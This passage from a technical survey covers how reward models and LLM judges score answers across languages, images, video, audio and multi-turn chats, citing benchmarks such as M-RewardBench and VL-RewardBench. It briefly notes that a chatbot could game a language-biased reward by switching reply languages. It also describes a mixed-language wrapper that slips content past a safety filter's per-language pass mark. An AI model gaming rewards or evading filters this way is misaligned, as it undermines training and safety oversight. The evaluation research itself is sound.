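Because only rejected answers were scored, another explanation is possible. A reward model that fails to detect the faults in a bad Hindi answer will score that answer higher, but it will not necessarily score a good Hindi answer higher. The cause would then be weaker judgement rather than a general tendency to give Hindi answers higher scores. Some of the accuracy results fit this explanation. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B ranked 99% of the English Chat pairs correctly, compared with 83% in Hindi and 74% in Hebrew. Scoring the chosen answers as well would show how much each explanation contributes.

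Zhou and colleagues tested whether uncertainty accounts for the shift. Their model of a score has four parts:

score = value of the content + β × surprise + language offset + noise

Surprise is the negative log-likelihood of the answer, which measures how improbable the text is under the language model underlying the reward model. The coefficient β sets how much surprise raises or lowers the score. Languages with more surprising text got higher scores on average. But adding the language as a variable usually improved the prediction of the score even when surprise was already included, so surprise does not fully explain the differences between languages.

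The pattern also broke down within individual languages. In Chat Hard, BTRM gave higher scores to more surprising answers in all 23 languages, while URM gave them lower scores in every language. The comparison between languages also depends on how surprise is measured. The researchers added up surprise over the whole answer, which made Hebrew 2.6 times as surprising as English to URM's underlying model. Averaged per token, the two languages were almost equal. Zhou and colleagues defend using the total because the content is the same in every language, while models split some languages into more tokens than others.

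### When the shift matters

If a reward model adds the same offset to every answer in a language, the offset cancels when two such answers to the same prompt are compared, so it changes neither their ranking nor pairwise accuracy. Best-of-N sampling is also unaffected, as long as all N answers are in one language. Reinforcement learning is less affected when the algorithm compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt.

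With a fixed pass mark T, however, the offset can change which answers pass. An answer that would score q without the offset passes if q + b > T, or q > T − b, so a positive offset effectively lowers the pass mark by b. If the pass mark is 0 and a poor answer scores −1 in English, an offset of 1.5 raises its Hindi version to 0.5, and it passes. A good answer that scores 1 in English would score 2.5 in Hindi, so the model still ranks the two correctly.

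Zhou and colleagues found large differences of this kind. They set one pass mark for all languages at the median score, so about half of all answers passed. Across the four scalar models and four categories, the pass rates of the most and least favoured languages differed by an average of 33 percentage points. On the safety questions, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B passed 23% of the rejected answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian. Its pairwise accuracy differed much less, at 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, so the problem is hard to see from accuracy alone.

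One of those questions was "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" The rejected answer accepts the premise, and the chosen answer challenges it. The model scored the chosen answer higher in both languages. But the rejected answer scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so it passed only in Ukrainian.

A shift between languages can therefore cause errors in several common uses of a reward model:

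- A safety filter with one pass mark lets more harmful answers through in some languages.
- A training set filtered with one pass mark contains weaker examples in the languages that get generous scores.
- A comparison of average scores can make a chatbot look better in Hindi than in English when it is not.
- A selection between answers in different languages favours the language with the higher offset.

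During training, a chatbot that is allowed to reply to English prompts in any language could earn a higher reward by switching languages without improving its answer. Zhou and colleagues raise this risk but did not train a model to test it.

The simplest correction is to subtract each language's offset, which amounts to setting a separate pass mark for each language. Zhou and colleagues estimated the offset as the difference between a language's average score and the overall average. With this correction, the average gap in pass rates fell from 33.4 to 11.6 points. Some of the gap remains because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others, and because a reward model may overrate one answer in Hindi and underrate another. Subtracting a single number cannot fix either problem. Estimating the offset also requires the same content in every language. If a developer calculated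 it from ordinary chatbot traffic, and the chatbot wrote worse answers in Hindi, the correction would hide the difference in quality.

Separate pass marks for each language also give attackers an opening, because the system has to identify the language first. Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English wrapper, and a standard language detector labelled 44% of the mixed prompts as English. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the median score was −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi, so the English pass mark was easier to reach. The mixed prompts had a 75% pass rate under the English mark, compared with 50% for pure English or pure Hindi.

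### Judges trained for many languages

M-Prometheus (Pombal and colleagues, 2025), trained on data in six languages, is one of two groups of open models intended to improve multilingual judging directly. Zhang and colleagues found that its 3B version scored 1.5 points above the Qwen2.5 model of the same size on M-RewardBench, and its 7B version scored 0.1 points above. On MM-Eval, the differences were 6.2 and 3.7 points. Anugraha and colleagues found that the 14B version scored 79.7% in English and 79.5% on M-RewardBench, so it was almost as accurate on translated text. Many newer judges are about 10 points more accurate in both settings.

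Anugraha and colleagues built mR3 with training data in 72 languages. They started with more than 3 million examples and had GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model, write three reasoned verdicts for each: one with instructions and reasoning in English, one with instructions in the example's language and reasoning in English, and one with both in the example's language. They kept only the examples for which all three verdicts were correct, discarded those that a smaller model could solve consistently, and selected 100,000 of the rest. The table shows the accuracy of three Qwen3 models before and after training on this data.

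| Starting model | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.0 → 89.7 | 84.5 → 87.6 | 80.1 → 82.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8 → 90.5 | 86.6 → 88.4 | 82.0 → 84.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.7 → 90.8 | 88.5 → 89.2 | 84.3 → 86.1 |

Every score rose, but much of the gain came from better judging in general. The gap between English and the translated questions shrank from 3.5 to 2.1 points for the smallest model, hardly changed for the 8B model, and grew from 1.3 to 1.6 points for the largest. Multilingual data still seems to help. The 14B version of R3, a similar judge trained only on English, scored 88.1% on M-RewardBench, slightly below its starting model.

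mR3 was most accurate with English instructions and English reasoning, whatever the language of the answer. Reasoning in the answer's own language improved the most with training, and several native speakers who reviewed it preferred it to English. A developer who wants only the verdict should probably start with English instructions, while one who shows the reasoning to local reviewers has a case for using their language.

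Zhang and colleagues used the same training data to reduce the preference for translated text. Their method separates a judge's internal representation into two parts, one that learns the signals associated with machine translation and one that the judge uses to reach its verdict. A training penalty limits how much information the two parts share. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, the method reduced the bias by an average of 80% on Belebele, 56% on Aya and 75% on XL-Sum. The resulting 8B judge scored 91.4% on M-RewardBench and 87.5% on MM-Eval, compared with 88.6% and 85.3% for the 8B mR3 model in the same study.

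A more accurate judge does not always produce a better chatbot. Anugraha and colleagues used two judges to train copies of the same chatbot and compared the copies' answers with those of GPT-4.1-mini in 23 languages. The chatbot won 39.1% of the comparisons before training, 45.2% after training with mR3, and 47.0% after training with Nemotron-Multilingual-49B, although mR3 is 10 points more accurate on MM-Eval. On INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages, mR3 helped more, raising accuracy from 65.0% to 68.8%, compared with 66.1% for Nemotron. GPT-4.1-mini also judged the chat comparisons, so some of the difference may reflect its preferences.

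### Languages with little training text

Evidence is scarcest for the languages in which reward models are most likely to fail. Gureja and colleagues list every language in M-RewardBench as high-resource or mid-resource, meaning that at least a moderate amount of training text exists. The benchmark has no Yoruba, Quechua or Lao, so its averages should not be applied to them. URM's accuracy was close to chance on the Hebrew Chat pairs, so scalar models in particular could do very badly in languages with even less training text.

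mR3 was trained in 72 languages but has not been tested in all of them. Anugraha and colleagues asked 20 native speakers to check its reasoning in 12 languages, an average of fewer than two people per language. Some of these were very low-resource languages absent from the training data. The speakers rated mR3's reasoning in the target language at 2.78 out of 3 for factual accuracy, compared with 2.06 for Qwen3-14B. These ratings are encouraging, but they measure the quality of the explanation, not how often the verdict is right.

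Researchers often use LLM judges in languages other than English with little checking. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. A search of titles and abstracts found 650 papers about LLM judges, of which only 33 used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. Most of the 33 used one judge, and only one paper combined the verdicts of several. The survey counts a judge as checked against human or reference labels if the paper reports agreement for at least one language, so a study of ten languages can qualify with evidence for only one.

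## Judging answers about images, video and audio

To judge an answer about a picture, a reward model has to recognize what is in the picture. On VL-RewardBench, a set of difficult pairs of answers about images, GPT-4o ranked about 65% of the pairs correctly in 2024, and GPT-5 about 82% in a 2026 study. These figures shouldn't be taken as accuracy on ordinary images, since the designers mostly chose pairs that weaker models had gotten wrong.

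There is less evidence on video and audio. LLM judges do about as well on answers about videos as on answers about images, but many score close to chance when comparing two computer-generated sounds. When researchers translated image questions into other languages but kept the same pictures, the best judges lost almost no accuracy, and several weaker ones lost 2 to 5 points.

### How VL-RewardBench works

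Each of the 1,250 items has one image, one question and two answers. The General category (183 items) contains open-ended requests. Hallucination (749) tests whether a judge notices when an answer describes something that isn't in the image. Reasoning (318) contains exam questions and maths problems with diagrams.

The General and Hallucination pairs come from five existing collections of preference data. To keep only the hard pairs, Li and colleagues filtered them with four small models: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Each model judged every pair three times, with the answers in random order, and its majority verdict counted. Human reviewers then checked the pairs that all four models got wrong and removed those with wrong labels, poor images or answers that differed only in style, which left 932 pairs.

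The Reasoning pairs did not go through this filter. Their questions come from the test sets MMMU-Pro and MathVerse, which supply correct answers but no pairs to compare. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers, and the team paired answers whose lengths differed by less than 10%. GPT-4o then drafted a label for each pair. People checked the labels and dropped pairs in which both answers were wrong.

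Li and colleagues tested 16 models, taking the majority of five verdicts on each pair. The table shows the percentage accuracy of seven of them. The macro average gives the three categories equal weight, so the large Hallucination category doesn't dominate it.

| Judge | Overall | Macro average | General | Hallucination | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28.3 | 33.9 | 31.6 | 19.1 | 51.1 |
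| Pixtral-12B | 35.8 | 40.4 | 35.6 | 25.9 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 39.5 | 43.0 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 56.2 | 53.9 | 42.6 | 57.3 | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.3 | 53.6 | 43.4 | 55.0 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.2 | 62.5 | 50.8 | 72.5 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 62.4 | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 |

The paper's abstract puts GPT-4o's overall accuracy at 65.4%, slightly below the 65.8% in its results table.

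### Why some judges score below 50%

Qwen2-VL-72B ranked only 39.5% of the pairs correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The score is this low mostly because of how the pairs were chosen, so it doesn't show that the model would do worse than chance on ordinary images.

Suppose a small model judges 1,000 pairs and gets 200 wrong, while a larger model from the same family gets 130 wrong. Related models tend to make the same mistakes, so suppose 110 of the larger model's errors are among the small model's 200. The larger model is right on 87% of all the pairs, but on a test made from only those 200 it would get 90 right, or 45%, which is below chance.

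The scores by category fit this explanation. All 16 models scored above 50% on Reasoning, where the pairs were chosen without the small models. On the other two categories combined, Qwen2-VL-72B scored about 34%. The smaller Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four filter models, scored 19.1% on Hallucination. Li and colleagues also tested models on randomly chosen pairs with the same mix of tasks. The Gemini models scored above 95% on these, compared with 58% and 67% on VL-RewardBench.

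Models from other families also did badly on the filtered pairs, including Pixtral-12B, which scored 25.9% on Hallucination. The filter therefore found mistakes that many models made in 2024, as intended. VL-RewardBench is useful for comparing how judges handle such mistakes, but it overstates how often they are wrong about images in general. The 95% may be too optimistic for some uses, since random pairs probably include many with an obvious fault.

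The choice of pairs may also explain why voting helped one judge and hurt two others. GPT-4o's macro average rose from 60.3% to 62.7% with seven verdicts per pair instead of one, but with five verdicts instead of one, Qwen2-VL-72B lost 1.7 points and Molmo-72B lost 2.6. Li and colleagues suggest that voting methods developed for text may not transfer directly to images. A simpler explanation is that voting makes a judge's usual verdict more consistent even when that verdict is wrong, so it should lower scores on pairs that the judge usually gets wrong. If a judge has a 60% chance of being right about a pair, the majority of five independent verdicts is right 68% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Repeated verdicts from one model are not independent, so the true effect would be smaller.

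### Is seeing harder than reasoning?

Li and colleagues conclude that judges have more trouble with visual perception than with reasoning. They report error rates above 67% on pairs where the right choice depends on whether an object is present or what it is, compared with an average of 41.8% on Reasoning pairs.

These figures are weak evidence for that conclusion, because the pairs about objects were filtered and the Reasoning pairs were not. The two best judges also show no consistent gap between Reasoning and Hallucination. GPT-4o scored slightly higher on Reasoning (70.5% against 67.6%), while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower (64.2% against 72.5%).

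GPT-4o's Reasoning score, 6.3 points above Gemini 1.5 Pro's, also needs some caution because GPT-4o wrote some of the answers and drafted the labels. Its draft labels could hardly sway reviewers when only one answer was right. But when both were right, reviewers saw GPT-4o's label and rationale while deciding which answer had the more complete and logical reasoning. With only 318 pairs, sampling error could also explain the lead. Gemini 1.5 Pro was ahead in the other two categories, so the two models' macro averages are almost equal only because of GPT-4o's lead in Reasoning.

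### A test with expert labels

*Multimodal RewardBench*, which researchers at Meta released in early 2025, has 5,211 triples covering image descriptions, college exam questions, maths, code, safety and short questions about pictures. The researchers did not choose pairs based on whether judges got them wrong. They paid experts $250 an hour to label the long answers, and recruited specialists in each of the 30 exam subjects. The experts labelled 2,421 triples, and the labels for the other 2,790 come from existing answer keys or reference answers.

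For each exam or maths question, one model wrote ten answers, and the team paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because both came from the same model, a judge could not easily pick the right one by its style. Experts then read the reasoning behind the right answers. It was flawed in about 40% of the pairs they checked, and the team discarded those pairs.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both scored 72.0%, and GPT-4o scored 71.5%. These averages hide large differences between categories:

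| Category | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| General correctness | 62.6 | 63.5 | 62.6 |
| General preference | 67.8 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Knowledge | 73.9 | 66.3 | 72.0 |
| Maths | 68.6 | 68.9 | 67.6 |
| Code | 65.1 | 55.5 | 62.1 |
| Social bias | 76.8 | 94.5 | 74.8 |
| Hateful memes | 60.6 | 58.2 | 58.8 |
| Short visual questions | 85.6 | 87.2 | 87.2 |

All three judges did far better on short visual questions than on maths, so this test gives no sign that visual perception is their main weakness. It does not rule that out, though, because the rejected answers to the short questions are wrong options or numbers, which may be easier to spot than an invented detail in a long description.

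Some weaker judges score below 50% here as well, and a filter cannot be the reason in the social bias category. One of the 508 questions in that category shows a photo of a person and asks whether the person is rich or poor. The correct answer to all 508 is "unclear", but Llama 3.2 11B chose it only 21% of the time. A judge can therefore score far below chance simply by preferring definite answers.

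The public version leaves out the 500 hateful memes because of their licence, so scores on it need a different baseline. Without the memes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy works out at 73.2%, not 72.0%.

### Reward models trained to judge images

The judges discussed so far are general-purpose models prompted to judge, but other teams have trained reward models for the task. One of the first was IXC-2.5-Reward, a scalar reward model for text, images and video. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared it on VL-RewardBench with later trained models, including the paper's own scalar model, Omni-RewardModel-BT.

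| Reward model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 62.4 |
| UnifiedReward | 60.6 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 66.5 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 66.0 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 69.0 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 84.7 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 70.0 |
| Omni-RewardModel-BT | 81.5 | 94.2 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

The table leaves out the overall scores because some of them are inconsistent with the category scores. For example, Omni-RewardModel-BT's reported overall accuracy is 76.3%, but its category scores imply about 84%.

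All four trained models beat GPT-4o on General and three beat it on Hallucination, but none came close to it on Reasoning. One likely reason is that the training data resembles part of the test. Omni-RewardModel-BT learned from more than 80,000 pairs from the RLAIF-V dataset and about 12,000 built from the VLFeedback dataset. VL-RewardBench takes pairs from both, but its Reasoning questions come from elsewhere. Even if no test pair appeared in the training data, the model would have learned what a good answer looks like in those datasets.

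Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in *BaseReward*. They trained several types of reward model on about 200,000 pairs from collections that include VLFeedback and RLHF-V, both also sources for VL-RewardBench. The table gives the average accuracy across each benchmark's categories.

| Reward model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge that names the better answer, before training | 53.1 | 64.4 |
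| The same judge after training | 73.1 | 69.3 |
| Scalar reward model | 75.6 | 64.5 |
| LLM judge trained to reason first (R1-Reward) | 71.4 | 82.2 |

Training raised the first judge's accuracy by 20 points on VL-RewardBench but by only 5 on *Multimodal RewardBench*. The scalar model was the best of these judges on VL-RewardBench but scored 18 points below R1-Reward on *Multimodal RewardBench*. Most of that gap comes from code, where the scalar model scored 49.3% and R1-Reward 79.6%, and from social bias, where they scored 42.9% and 99.6%. The two scored almost the same on short visual questions.

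Zhang, Yang and colleagues think that the judge's advantage on safety and code comes mainly from knowledge already in the underlying model, and that a scalar model might catch up if given the right training data. They chose the scalar design for their own model, BaseReward, because it is simpler and takes less compute to run during reinforcement learning. Replacing the usual single scoring layer with two layers raised its overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 71.2% to 76.5% in their tests.

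The BaseReward paper reports that its model beats earlier systems by about 18% on VL-RewardBench and 11% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, another image benchmark. But the researchers also used these two benchmarks to compare designs, so the final scores may be somewhat inflated. A developer choosing a trained reward model should test it on images and answers from a source not in its training data.

### Scores of newer judges

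*Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score for a prompted judge in these studies. It tested 22 models on VL-RewardBench and translations of it. On the English version, GPT-5 scored 81.7%, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 78.6%, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 72.0%. Some other recent models scored much lower, including Claude 4.5 Haiku at 54.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at 40.2%. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so current models may score higher.

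GPT-5's 16-point lead over GPT-4o's 2024 score may partly reflect a change in scoring. Laskar and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the two accuracies, while the original study took a majority vote. They also asked each judge for a brief reason. Pixtral-12B, which both studies tested, scored 35.8% in the original study and 43.2% in the later one.

GPT-5 is still weak on the General pairs. Averaged over all the languages in the study, it scored 60.9% on General, 83.6% on Hallucination and 87.7% on Reasoning. Omni-RewardModel-BT scored 81.5% on General but only 60.4% on Reasoning. This suggests using Omni-RewardModel-BT for open-ended answers and GPT-5 for answers with a result to check. However, General has only 183 pairs, and Omni-RewardModel-BT was trained on data from some of the same sources.

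*Multimodal RewardBench* shows less progress. GPT-5 Mini scored 71.3% on its English version in the 2026 study, close to the best result from early 2025. It beat GPT-4o by about 13 points on the other image benchmark but had no clear lead on this one. Its score might have been higher with the original prompt, and the study did not run the larger GPT-5 on this benchmark because of the cost.

Formatting errors help explain one of LLaVA-Critic's low scores. LLaVA-Critic-7B, an open model trained specifically to judge answers about images, scored only 50.1% in English. Across all the languages, about 31% of its outputs did not follow the required format, and Laskar and colleagues count an output as wrong if their program cannot extract a verdict from it. If every badly formatted output failed this way, about 71% of the model's readable verdicts were correct. Developers who use such a model should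 check how many of its verdicts their software can read before concluding that it judges answers about images poorly.

Pairwise tests also give only indirect evidence about best-of-N sampling, where the reward model has to find the best of many answers, although VL-RewardBench scores correlate strongly with best-of-N gains on one set of exam questions. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) introduces a more direct test, MR²Bench-Image, in which human annotators ranked eight answers to each of 240 prompts from best to worst. The answers come from models as strong as GPT-5 and as weak as LLaVA-7B, so the set includes both easy and close comparisons. A companion set covers video.

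### Video, audio and generated media

Omni-RewardBench, from Jin and colleagues, covers the widest range of media. It has 3,725 pairs across nine tasks. In four of them, the model responds in text to text, an image, a video or an audio clip. In the other five, it creates or edits an image, a video, a sound or a 3D object. The videos in the question-answering task last about three and a half minutes on average, and the audio clips about ten seconds.

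Every pair comes with a written criterion, because the better answer can depend on what the user wants. For example, one image description might suit a user who wants a short summary, and the other a user who wants every object listed. Three annotators labelled each pair under its criterion and could call it a tie. The team dropped 23% of the items for invalid criteria and a further 15% for conflicting preferences.

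The next table shows accuracy in percent. With ties included, the judge has three options, so guessing scores 33% instead of 50%. The last column averages all tested models except the team's own.

| Task | GPT-4o, ties excluded | GPT-4o, ties included | Average model, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers to text | 86.9 | 78.2 | 78.4 |
| Text answers about images | 75.6 | 61.7 | 68.6 |
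| Text answers about videos | 77.1 | 69.3 | 73.8 |
| Text answers about audio | 71.0 | 62.8 | 66.4 |
| Generated images | 69.6 | 59.3 | 64.6 |
| Generated videos | 73.2 | 65.0 | 66.6 |
| Generated audio | 53.3 | 44.5 | 52.6 |
| Generated 3D objects | 77.7 | 70.9 | 63.5 |
| Edited images | 73.9 | 69.9 | 58.1 |

GPT-4o scored 11 points lower when judging answers about images than when judging answers to text prompts. The same team labelled both sets, which makes this comparison fairer than one between separate benchmarks, but the questions and answers still differ. The slightly higher score on video doesn't show that video is easier to judge, because the video answers come from only four models and differences between those models may be easier to see.

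Generated audio is the clearest weakness. Only six existing models could handle the two audio tasks, and they scored between 40.7% and 60.9% on generated sounds. Omni-RewardModel-BT scored 66.4%, up from 54.8% for its base model, although none of its training pairs contained audio. Training on text, images and video seems to have improved its general ability to compare outputs, including sounds.

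The missing audio scores distort the overall ranking. With ties included, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the highest overall score, at 66.5%, and GPT-4o has 64.6%. But Claude's average covers only seven tasks, because it has no scores for the two audio tasks. On the same seven tasks, GPT-4o averages 67.8%, which is higher than Claude's score.

Scores that include ties also favour scalar reward models. A scalar model gives each answer a number, and two answers almost never get the same one, so the tester has to decide how close the numbers must be to count as a tie. Jin and colleagues used the cutoff that gave each scalar model its highest accuracy on the test itself. A developer has to set the cutoff on other data, so the model will probably score lower.

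Reward models built for one medium can judge it very well. The small image scorer HPSv2 had the highest score on generated images (73.7%, ties excluded), and UnifiedReward had the highest on generated videos (79.8%). However, HPSv2 scored close to chance on text answers about images and videos.

Reward models need specific training to apply written criteria. When Jin and colleagues trained their scalar model without examples that state a criterion, its accuracy with ties included fell from 65.4% to 58.7% overall, and from 60.2% to 49.8% on answers about images. A reward model that has learned only general preferences may therefore fail to follow an instruction to reward something else.

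### The same pictures in 25 languages

The Omni-RewardBench tasks all use different items, but Laskar and colleagues made a comparison in which only the language changes. They used Gemini 3 Pro to translate the questions and answers in VL-RewardBench into 24 languages and kept the images and labels the same. One of the languages is Kazakh, which has little training text and does not appear in M-RewardBench.

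In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite compared two answers about a picture of a dog tied to a bench. One answer described the scene correctly, and the other added an inscription on the bench that isn't there. In English, the model chose the correct answer, but in French it chose the one with the invented inscription and praised its detail.

The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the judges.

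| Judge | English | Average of 25 languages | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 78.6 | 78.1 | 76.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 71.2 | 73.2 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 65.3 | 63.4 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.9 | 62.2 | 58.5 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 62.0 | 58.8 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.2 | 45.0 | 40.1 |

The best judges lose about as little outside English as recent LLM judges do on translated text. GPT-5's loss was well within sampling error, and GPT-5 Nano did slightly better outside English. The open models lost more, especially in Kazakh, where InternVL-3.5-14B fell by 8.7 points. A developer who needs a judge for a language like Kazakh has a good reason to pay for a stronger model, though results from one such language are weak evidence about others.

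These losses might be larger on randomly chosen pairs than on those in VL-RewardBench. Most of its pairs were included because four small models misjudged them in English, perhaps sometimes because of a particular phrase. Translation can remove that phrase and make the pair easier, which would offset some of the judge's weakness in the new language.

Translation quality has the opposite effect. When Laskar and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Pro with two weaker translators, Qwen3-VL-32B's average accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.4% with one and 58.1% with the other. The Qwen3-VL judges kept the same ranking, which the team takes as evidence that the differences between languages come from the judges. The stable ranking is good evidence about which judge is better but weaker evidence about how much accuracy is lost in each language, because changing the translator moved the scores more than changing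 the language usually did.

The team checked Gemini 3 Pro's translations by translating a sample of about 200 items back into English, and a reviewer found serious errors in 0.5% of them. Back-translation can hide awkward phrasing, but a native speaker who read 300 Bengali items directly found no serious errors.

In the study's second test, on charts, GPT-5 supplied the labels instead of human annotators, so a judge's score measures how often it agrees with GPT-5. In a sample of 300 items, at least two of three human reviewers agreed with GPT-5 on 93.5%. Of the 15 open models tested on charts, 13 scored highest in English and 10 scored lowest in Kazakh.

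Some judges favour an answer because of its position, first or second, and average accuracy hides this. Laskar and colleagues measured the bias as the difference in a judge's accuracy between the two orders. Qwen3-VL-4B had an average accuracy of 61.9% and a difference of 36 points, so it was right about 80% of the time in one order and 44% in the other. The problem is worse outside English. For the InternVL-3.5 models, the average difference was 16 points in English and 31 in the other languages. A developer can detect this bias by running each pair in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes.

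Training on translated data helps. After Laskar and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on a translated version of *Multimodal RewardBench*, its accuracy on the translated VL-RewardBench was about 10 points higher than that of the original model prompted to give reasons. The team has released this training data, so some future high scores on *Multimodal RewardBench* may come from models that trained on its questions.

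## Judging conversations of many turns

A reward model can judge a conversation in two ways. In last-reply judging, it picks the better of two candidate replies to the same conversation history. In whole-conversation judging, it compares two complete conversations. Researchers call both tasks "multi-turn", so a reward model that does well on a multi-turn test may be good at only one.

In one test on chats with at least four user messages, leading reward models agreed with people about the better last reply 63% to 69% of the time. In another, reward models and LLM judges picked the better of two everyday conversations about 76% to 82% of the time. The tests use different data, so the higher figures don't mean that whole conversations are easier to judge than last replies. The results also don't show how much accuracy reward models lose from having many turns to judge.

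### How good replies can add up to a bad conversation

Suppose a woman is planning a weekend in Lisbon with her parents, and mentions in her second message that her father uses a wheelchair. She then asks about restaurants, a museum and tram tickets, and gets clear, friendly answers. In her sixth message, she asks where to watch the sunset. The assistant recommends a hilltop terrace, describes the view and suggests arriving half an hour early, but her father can't get there in his wheelchair because the only way up is a long flight of steps.

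Each of the six replies looks good on its own. A reward model that receives only the last message and reply can't detect the mistake in the sixth, but one that also receives the history can, and it should score a reply that recommends a terrace with a lift higher.

Now suppose the assistant made its mistake earlier, by recommending a museum without step-free access, and both candidates for the sixth reply are fine. Both candidates share the history containing that recommendation, so last-reply judging can't penalise it. The mistake would count against the assistant only in a comparison with another conversation where it chose a suitable museum.

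In *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) describe a similar pattern in dialogues that people rated both turn by turn and as a whole. Some replies scored well individually even though the assistant was drifting from what the user wanted and leaving out important steps.

### What common preference data teaches

Most preference data for training reward models consists of single-turn pairs or pairs of conversations that differ only in the last reply. Such data is cheaper to collect because an annotator reads one history and two replies instead of two long conversations. The Skywork collection of about 80,000 pairs, which developers have used to train several leading reward models, is mostly this kind of data.

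Training on these pairs leaves part of the score untested. Suppose a scalar reward model's score for a conversation is h + r, where h depends only on the history and r depends on how well the last reply fits it. Because the training loss depends only on the difference between two scores, h cancels:

(h + r_chosen) − (h + r_rejected) = r_chosen − r_rejected

The model could give the Lisbon conversation an h of +3 or −3 for the unsuitable museum without changing the loss. But when the model compares two whole conversations with different histories, h no longer cancels and can determine which one scores higher.

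The model should still learn something about earlier turns, because a reply in the middle of one conversation resembles a last reply in another. Chen and colleagues found that judges trained on single replies could predict preferences between whole conversations to some extent, and that transfer from whole conversations to single replies worked better.

In training, reward models still commonly judge only the last reply. The *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a reward model for spoken dialogue that compares the assistant's new reply with a reference reply to the same conversation history.

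### Accuracy on the last reply

In *AMULET*, Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues (2025) tested how well judges choose the better final reply in long chats. They took conversations with at least four user messages from three existing preference datasets, and also reported results for those with at least seven. The table shows accuracy in percent on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where people chose the better reply.

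| Judge | Test split, 4+ user messages | Training split, 4+ | Training split, 7+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM 70B (scalar) | 68.7 | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| QRM 27B (scalar) | 63.3 | 64.8 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B (scalar) | 66.3 | 65.8 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 55.7 | 57.6 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o, dialogue-act prompt | 59.8 | 60.2 | 58.8 |

The three scalar models came from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, so their scores in the sixties look poor, but the length of the conversations may not be the cause. Ramnath and colleagues found many pairs in which the two replies meant the same thing or were equally plausible, and the datasets have no label for a tie. The study also didn't test short conversations from the same sources, so we don't know whether the models do better on those.

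Accuracy hardly changed between conversations with at least four user messages and those with at least seven. Across all the datasets, no scalar model's accuracy changed by more than 1.5 points. GPT-4o with the simple prompt lost 4.3 points on the Anthropic data but gained 3.9 on the Nectar data. These comparisons understate any effect of extra turns because the group with at least four messages includes the conversations with at least seven. The longer conversations also cover different topics, which could hide an effect or create one.

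GPT-4o's scores aren't directly comparable with those of the scalar models. A scalar model scores each reply separately, so the order of the replies doesn't matter. GPT-4o judged every pair in both orders and got credit only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, compared with 50% for a scalar model.

The scoring rule matters a lot for the dialogue-act prompt, which has GPT-4o label the purpose of each turn, such as asking a question, giving thanks or correcting a mistake, before it chooses a reply. On the Anthropic test split, GPT-4o was right in both orders on 59.8% of pairs and gave conflicting verdicts on 15.9%. Half credit for the conflicting verdicts would raise its accuracy to 67.8%, close to the best scalar model's 68.7%.

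Ramnath and colleagues also built a "jury" that uses further prompts when the verdicts conflict. One of these prompts compares the replies on conversational principles such as relevance and truthfulness. The final prompt asks only for a choice and an explanation. The jury scored 64.1% on the Anthropic test split, 4.3 points more than the dialogue-act prompt alone, but most of that gain comes from fewer conflicting verdicts. If conflicts earned half credit, the jury would score 66.6%, slightly less than the dialogue-act prompt alone. On the other datasets, the jury's gains of about 4 to 7 points would shrink to 2 points or less. The jury is useful when someone needs a firm verdict on every pair, but these results are weak evidence that it judges conversations better.

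### Accuracy on whole conversations

In *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared judgments of whole conversations with human labels. Ten students talked to two chatbots about everyday topics for 2 to 10 turns. Five language researchers then chose and rated 600 of the conversations, and a majority vote decided which conversation in each pair was better.

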